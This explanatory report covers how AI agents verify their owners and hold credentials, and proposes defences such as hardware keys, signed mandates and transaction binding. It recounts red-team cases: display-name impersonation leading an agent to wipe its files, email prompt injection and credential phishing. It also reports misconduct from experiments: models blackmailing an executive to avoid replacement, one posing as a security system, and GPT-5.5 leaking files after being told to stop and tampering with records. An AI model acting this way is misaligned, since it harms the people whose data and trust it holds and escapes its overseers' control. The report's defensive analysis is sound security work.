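One researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the name changes.

The researcher next opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as Chris because of the name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the contents of its memory and settings files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), the study's record of file edits, shows that the new name was "Amber" and that Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

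The same trick worked again about a week later. Shapira, posing as Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency involving a dangerous man and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes colleagues were asking Shapira about the message. If an impostor fooled the client's agent this way, her accountant could receive new bank details from her real mailbox.

Other results suggest that the agents judged requests more by how suspicious they looked than by who had sent them. One agent rejected more than fourteen variations of fake "administrator override" tags. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. Ash gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person.

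### Asking the wrong person twice

Ash asked for confirmation before one of its most destructive actions. Shapira had emailed it a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash checked again, and she approved again. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which Chris had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on Proton's website.

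Shapira used her own name, so she wasn't impersonating anyone, but she wasn't the owner either. Ash put both questions to her, the person who had made the request, so an impostor could also have answered yes to both.

Doug and Mira were more cautious when a researcher emailed them from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and that the agents should stop obeying the "fake Andy". The story was false, and both agents were right to refuse. However, they checked it by asking Andy on Discord. They accepted his reply, "I am still me, your creator," as proof, although a thief in control of the account would have written much the same.

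The agents then compared their conclusions and treated their agreement as extra assurance, although both had relied on the same Discord account. This is like two approvers each calling the same altered phone number.

An agent that can read and send mail in its owner's name might email her a request for confirmation, find it in her inbox and answer it itself. Nobody in the study tested this, but Flux once mistook its own Discord posts for messages from a second copy of itself, and took about six minutes to work out what was happening.

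### How far the results go

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure failure rates or record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agent fooled by the display name ran on Kimi and the two that rejected the email ran on Claude, but they faced different attacks, so the study doesn't show which model is better at recognising its owner. Newer models may do better than either.

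The set-up was looser than OpenClaw recommends. In a revised version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw's agents are not meant to serve several people at once, and that OpenClaw advises keeping untrusted people out of channels such as Discord. Following that advice avoids much of what went wrong with Ash. But an agent that reads its owner's mail still gets messages from strangers, because anyone can email the owner.

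### Similar flaws in released software

To address this problem, OpenClaw has a list of the people who may control the agent. According to IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), the software recognised them by their display names, so an attacker only had to learn one trusted name and adopt it. OpenClaw's developers quickly fixed the flaw for Telegram, but in June it remained on Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams.

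Storing permanent IDs is better, provided the right ID gets onto the list. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains how an attacker could take a trusted person's display name before the service restarted. The software could then look up the name, find the attacker's account and save its permanent ID as trusted. The attacker would keep his access even if he later changed his display name back.

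A flaw in AgenticMail, which gives AI agents real email addresses and phone numbers, didn't require a false name at all. Debian's *CVE-2026-57495*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker named after the flaw's number in a public catalogue, describes how it worked:

1. Anyone could send an email that reached a particular inbox, called the bridge inbox.
2. The software reacted by resuming the operator's session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission checks switched off.
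3. It copied the sender's address, the subject and a preview of the message into the text that the agent read.

A stranger could therefore put an instruction in the subject line, a form of prompt injection, and the agent might carry it out with the operator's login. The agent could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. *CVE-2026-57495* (2026), published on 20 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and classes it as missing authentication for a critical function.

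The developers evidently knew such a check was necessary. Another part of AgenticMail, which handles the operator's emailed replies to the agent's questions, compared the sender's address with the operator's and rejected the message if they didn't match. The more dangerous part had no such check. Corrected versions of the four affected packages are available, including those for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw.

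Neither entry includes details of how the corrected versions verify the sender. If they compare addresses, as the reply handler did, they will keep out most strangers but not an intruder in the operator's mailbox, such as the ones in Barracuda's simulation. A sender can also forge an address, so the comparison depends on the mail system detecting forgeries. If another of the operator's agents has permission to send mail, it could write to the bridge inbox from her genuine address and wake a session with far more power than its own.

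### Why the answer proves nothing

Doug and Mira's check is circular when the account itself is in doubt, and so is a check that compares email addresses. In both, the evidence of identity comes from the suspect account, so an impostor who controls the account also supplies the evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a thief controls Andy's Discord account. Andy and the thief would both answer "yes, it's me", so the chance of a thief stays at 5%, however many agents ask. If the person instead passes a check that Andy always passes and a thief passes once in a hundred attempts, the chance of a thief falls to about 0.05%.

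People make the same mistake when they try to verify a suspicious email by replying to it, but a person who notices can check by phone or in person. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often can't reach a trusted third party outside the platforms that may be compromised. The owner therefore has to set up another way to check before anything goes wrong.

### Binding the owner to a key

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions. That would probably have stopped the false Chris, but they call it a partial fix that works only on one platform. It also fails if someone takes over the owner's real account. They say that agents will remain vulnerable to such attacks as long as they rely on the identity a sender presents instead of cryptographic or multi-factor proof. They don't design a system that uses such proof.

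Security keys and passkeys already provide most of what one would need. A workable version might go like this:

1. While setting up the agent, the owner registers the public key of a phone or security key. The program that runs the agent stores it where the agent can't change it.
2. When the agent receives a request that could do serious damage, the program stops and sends the owner's device a random challenge along with the exact request.
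3. The owner reads the request and approves it with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The program checks the signature and allows that one action.

The false Chris could still have opened a private channel with Ash, but the order to delete its files would have appeared on the real Chris's phone.

The program has to do the checking because a model might believe a false message that the owner has already approved. Where the program keeps the public key is just as important. Ash could edit its own instructions, so if the program had kept the key there, the impostor could have told Ash to replace it with his own.

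The agent also mustn't be able to operate the device, so a phone mirrored to the agent's laptop is a poor choice. A plain security key is safer because it needs a touch, but it has no screen, so the owner has to rely on the computer to show what she is approving.

| Test | Display name | Permanent account ID | Registered key that needs a touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent read the secret? | There is no secret, and anyone can copy the name | There is no secret, but knowing the ID isn't enough to use it | No |
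| Can it work it out from other records? | There is nothing to work out | There is nothing to work out | No |
| Can it operate the device or channel? | Yes, from any account with the same name | Yes, if it works in the owner's logged-in account | No, but it can ask her for a touch |
| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | Yes, if it can edit the agent's instructions | Yes, if it can edit the agent's instructions | Only if the public key is within its reach |

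An owner who had to approve everything would soon approve without reading. It makes sense to reserve the key for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions, messages to many people and any change to who controls the agent. Sending the owner's mail to someone new should require the key too, given how easily Ash handed over its emails. Overnight tasks that need the key would have to wait for her unless she had signed a permission in advance.

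### When the owner loses the key

If the owner loses her only registered device, the agent can't tell her from an impostor and should refuse both. Doug and Mira refused someone claiming to be Andy, who offered them a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The reply was sound, but a real Andy who had lost his accounts would have received it too.

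A spare key solves this, as it does for any other login. Without one, the owner has to bypass the agent. She controls the machine it runs on, so she can stop the program, register a new key and restart it.

The login to that machine then becomes the trust anchor. An impostor has to get access to the computer in her home or, if the agent runs on a rented server as in the study, get past the hosting company's recovery procedure. An agent that reads her mail could use an emailed recovery link, so the hosting account needs its own security key or a recovery code on paper.

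It would help if the program waited several days before trusting a new key, much as DNS resolvers wait before trusting a new root key. During the wait, it could warn the owner on every channel it has and let them cancel the change with any existing key. An owner who has lost every key would have to do without the agent's riskier functions for those days.

Stopping the agent should need much less proof, just as reporting a lost credential does. The choice is harder for an agent that other people depend on, such as one that runs a company's payments, because an impostor could do real damage by switching it off.

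## Giving an agent its own credential: the Agent Authenticator proposal

An agent that has recognised its owner still has to log in to her bank, mailbox and shops, and it usually does so as her. It works in a browser where she is already logged in, or it presents an access token, which gives any program that holds it access to her account. The service receives the same cookie or token whoever makes the request. If the accountant's client denies having changed her bank details, the service's records may not show whether she did it, her agent did it alone, or a thief directed the agent.

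### Borrowed logins and broad tokens

South (2025) reviewed this practice in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. South wants agents to act visibly on their users' behalf instead of impersonating them. The agent would prove which permissions the user had given it, and the service could tell it apart from her. Her bank could then let the agent read statements but not move money, and could cut off the agent without locking her out.

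South finds that existing standards work well when a person connects an assistant to her own accounts and stays at the keyboard. They work less well when the agent continues working after she leaves, deals with several organisations or passes tasks to other agents. An agent that operates a browser bypasses them altogether because it uses the same pages and buttons as she does.

Companies have similar trouble telling their agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. If five agents share a key, the key can't show which of them deleted a file.

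A broad token also makes a hijacking more damaging. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, recounts a 2025 case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Someone planted instructions in a message on a public project. An agent read the message, and because its one token covered every project its user could open, it was able to go into the private ones and publish their contents.

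### What agents do with credentials they find

An agent can also give away credentials without an attacker's involvement. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe a test by Okta, the login company whose page the attackers imitated at Cloudflare. The testers built a website for an invented pie business and told an OpenClaw agent to fill in its inquiry form. The agent typed its entire store of credentials into the email field, separated by commas, though nobody had asked for them. A real business would have received all of them, including passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub.

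The agent ran on a small "uncensored" model, designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result reveals little about mainstream assistants. Agents built on Claude often recognised suspicious requests and refused them. But in another test an agent disclosed a refresh token, which lets its holder keep renewing access to an account, and only then warned that the owner should revoke it. Kirk and Daly give no failure rates, and Okta sells tools for controlling agents. Their main point, that agents "can't expose secrets they were never given", holds whatever the rates are.

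*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* reports 2026 experiments in which agents with limited rights worked on databases where a settings table contained the administrator's password. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly in a task that they couldn't complete with their own rights. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24.

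In one task, the agents never came across the password. In 127 of its 288 trials, they guessed a more powerful identity, such as "admin", and tried again with it. The database refused every attempt.

### Anthropic's mailbox experiments

The agents in those tests seem to have been careless or eager to finish a task. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on more deliberate misuse. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the design. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a role at a fictional company, the goal of promoting American industry, and the ability to read and send email. Each model then learned three things from the mailbox:

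- The company was giving up its American focus.
- It was about to replace the model with a newer version.
- The executive in charge was hiding an affair.

The researchers counted a reply as blackmail only if another model judged it to be blackmail and a text search found the right address and threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

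The set-up left the models few other options, because they learned that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up had forced "binary choices between failure and harm". When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The researchers had not seen the harmful behaviour in real use.

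Other results make the experiments harder to dismiss. VentureBeat reports that explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it thought it was in a test. So the artificial set-up may have lowered the rate in some runs, even though it raised the overall rate.

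In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 also posed as an automated security system. It emailed the executive's wife about his affair without threatening him, and cited a company policy that didn't exist. Since it was using the company's own email, checking the sender's address would probably not have exposed the impersonation.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. The company found that training on near copies of the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on the reasons for good behaviour worked better. In one comparison, training on examples of good conduct lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to 3%.

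A perfect score is reassuring, but the scenario is now well known, and the earlier models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Anthropic's figures also cover only its own models.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a newer model could still use a person's files against him. In their simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and misleading investors about how much money was left. In one run, it found evidence in his files, sent it to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop.

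Many people would sympathise with the agent, but it could have refused to help instead, and if it had been wrong about the fraud, it would have exposed an innocent man's private records. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their example shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

Since a bank or an accountant can't tell which model a client's agent uses, they need limits that work for any model.

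### How the Agent Authenticator would work

Ganesan, an independent researcher, published a design for such limits in November 2026. It gives the agent its own keys, much as a security key does for a person, but the agent never holds them. A separate program, the authenticator, uses the computer's security chip to store a different key for each service and signs requests for the agent.

Suppose the accountant's client wants an agent to handle her household bills. The process would go roughly like this:

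1. The authenticator creates a key pair for her bank. It sends the bank the public key, with evidence of how well the chip protects the private one.
2. It drafts a permission in plain language, which Ganesan calls a mandate. The mandate names the bank, what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The client signs it with her passkey, and the bank stores the agent's key as a separate credential that it can revoke on its own.
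3. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. The program that runs the agent reads the bank's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so a planted instruction can't pass off a fake site as the bank.
4. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary of it to her phone, and she signs that one action with her passkey.
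5. The authenticator signs the request. The bank checks the signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

Each request also carries one marker showing that the agent is acting within its mandate and another showing whether a person approved this particular action. The bank can therefore tell whether a request comes from the client, from her agent doing routine work, or from her agent acting with her approval.

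The authenticator records everything it signs or refuses, including the agent, the person whose mandate it used, the action and the outcome. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and the services receive the latest fingerprint, so deleting an entry leaves a detectable gap. The agent can't write to this record, which is a sensible precaution because agents sometimes alter evidence when a user asks them to. In the simulation with Marcus, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one.

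Under this design, the agent on the pie shop's website would have had no credentials to type, and a stolen backup wouldn't contain the key. But the design does little to limit what an agent can read. An agent with a mandate to read mail would still see the accountant's emailed code, and one with a mandate to send mail could still send a threat unless messages to new recipients needed approval. The client also has to stop letting the agent use her login, because an agent in her logged-in browser can act without a mandate.

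| Test | Access token in a settings file | Agent's own key in a security chip | Approval on the owner's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the secret? | Yes, if it can open the file | No | No |
| Can it work it out from other records? | No, but it may find another copy | No | No |
| Can it operate the device or channel? | Yes, for anything the token allows | Yes, within the mandate | Only if it controls the phone |
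| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | Yes, if the token covers account settings | Only if the owner signs a wider mandate | Only if it can register another passkey as hers |

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the full Agent Authenticator, and Ganesan reports no measurements. Ganesan estimates that the design would have blocked three of the five real incidents examined in the paper and contained the other two, including the GitHub case.

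Many of the proposal's parts already exist. The client could sign a mandate with an ordinary passkey, and published standards cover tokens that name both a person and the program acting for her. Companies can buy products that list agents in their staff directories or check each action at a gateway. Ganesan knows of no product that ties an agent's hardware key to a permission signed with a person's passkey.

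The design also has technical gaps. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware might pose as the agent, although it couldn't forge the owner's approval. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. Services would also have to accept the new credentials. Otsuka and colleagues found no existing standard that covers an agent's identity from start to finish, and they considered OpenID's work on agents only a partial answer.

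### One payment of €500

Signing a single action resembles a rule that European banks already follow. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires a payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee. The provider must also generate a code specific to that amount and payee, and accept it only for that payment. The regulation calls this dynamic linking, while security engineers call it transaction binding. According to the European Banking Authority, the rule applies to electronic payments that customers make remotely.

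The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) does not prescribe a technology, so a bank may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs. The EU is now revising its payment law, and DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025.

Suppose the client tells her agent to pay a plumber €500, but an instruction planted in an email makes the agent set up a €5,000 payment to a thief instead.

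Without binding, the bank texts her only a six-digit code. She has just asked for a payment and is expecting a code, so she types it in. The code approves whatever payment the agent has set up, and she finds out what she approved when she reads her statement.

With binding, the bank computes the code from the amount, the account number and a value it uses only once. The message shows that the code is for €5,000 to an account she doesn't know, which gives her a chance to stop. If the agent had set up the right payment and changed it after she approved, the code would no longer match, and the bank would reject the payment even if she noticed nothing.

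| What happens | Code not bound to a payment | Code bound to amount and payee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets up the right payment | The plumber gets €500 | The plumber gets €500 |
| The agent changes the payment before she approves | The thief gets the money | The thief gets the money only if she misses the change |
| The agent changes the payment after she approves | The thief may get the money | The bank rejects the payment |
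| The agent copies the thief's account number from a forged invoice | The thief gets €500 | The thief gets €500 unless she checks the number |

The forged invoice is the hardest case because the amount is right and few people know their plumber's account number. Binding proves that she approved this payment to this account, but not that the account belongs to the plumber. She can check that by calling him on a number she already had. She could also limit the agent to payees she has paid before.

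Approving every small payment would be tedious, so a person might sign a permission in advance. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes permissions that fix every detail except those the person deliberately leaves open, set limits on the open details, and expire after a set time or number of uses. For example, the client might let her agent buy train tickets from one company, up to €60 each, five times this month. If the agent were hijacked, it could waste at most €300, and only on train tickets, whereas an agent with her saved card details could spend up to the card's limit anywhere.

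### Text the agent can't change

An ordinary passkey can sign a payment without new hardware. A program hashes the payment's details and uses the hash in the challenge that the passkey signs. If anyone changes a digit of the account number, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Ganesan uses this method, as do Kodathala and colleagues.

But a security key has no display. If the agent wrote the text on the client's screen, she could read "€500 to the plumber" while signing for €5,000 to someone else. So the text has to come from a program the agent can't influence, which should produce it from the same data the bank will act on. The agent may add its own explanation, but only in a box that marks it as untrusted.

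Kodathala and colleagues built a system that does this and used 15 language models as approvers. The approvers caught 30% of harmful requests when given the agent's description and 98% when given text from the trusted program. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well a tired customer would do.

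The researchers also found that approving on a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same computer. This holds only if the agent cannot control the prompt. An agent that operates the whole desktop might click "approve" itself, so if her agent has that much access, the client should still ask for approval on her phone.

### Approval fatigue

Accurate text helps only if she reads it. South expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex. Suppose she wrongly approves one in fifty harmful requests. If an agent can send her twenty, she has a 33% chance of approving at least one. If it can send only three, the chance is 6%.

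Kodathala and colleagues therefore limit how often an agent may ask, merge duplicate requests and lock out an agent after repeated refusals. Even so, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Real people might do better or worse, but the result is a good reason not to rely on approval alone.

Fatigue is also why NIST stopped accepting login prompts that people can approve without transferring a code. Choosing the code from a short list isn't enough, because a user may guess correctly. NIST also recommends limiting how many prompts a service sends between successful logins.

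These rules cover logins rather than an agent's payments, but the same reasoning applies to both. A fingerprint on a phone is nearly as easy to give by reflex as a tap. Copying a code takes more attention, though the client could still do it without reading what the code is for.

For larger payments, a bank could ask her to type the last four digits of the payee's account number from a paper invoice or an old statement. She would then have to look at something the agent can't change, and a swapped account would usually fail the check.

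Fewer requests would also help, but that requires a broader mandate, which lets a hijacked agent do more. South acknowledges this conflict. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that sending each request to a person's device can keep up with agents that act at machine speed. A household agent that pays a few bills a month is a much easier case than a company's agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

### Mail agents that can only read

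A stricter approach is to keep agents from acting at all. In *Agentic Email* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler applies Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta" to agents that manage people's mail. The term describes an agent that reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal information through the agent, and an ordinary mail agent has them.

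One person Fowler spoke to gives the agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies into a plain text file, which can't hide instructions the way a formatted email can, and a person reviews them before they are sent. The agent still reads strangers' text and private mail, but it can't send anything. Fowler thinks this removes much of the danger, though not all.

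This arrangement would have stopped Zenity's browser takeover, because the agent couldn't have run a script or passed on a code. The models in Anthropic's experiments could only have drafted their threats, and a person would have had to send them. The arrangement does nothing against an outsider who already has a copy of the mailbox, and a hijacked agent could still leave a warning from the bank out of its summary.

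The main objection is that an agent like this can't do most of what people want from one. It can summarise the morning's mail, but it can't confirm a meeting, book a train or check a claim on a website. Fowler concedes that it is "far less capable" and thinks safety may require this. In February 2026 he had not heard of any major incident involving mail agents, and he acknowledged that he might be alarmist.

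A person could keep some of the benefits of an agent by splitting the work between two. One would read mail offline and write drafts. The other would have internet access, its own credential and a narrow mandate, but no access to the mailbox, and she would pass it each task herself. If the second agent booked a train, it would need her help with any emailed code, a small inconvenience.
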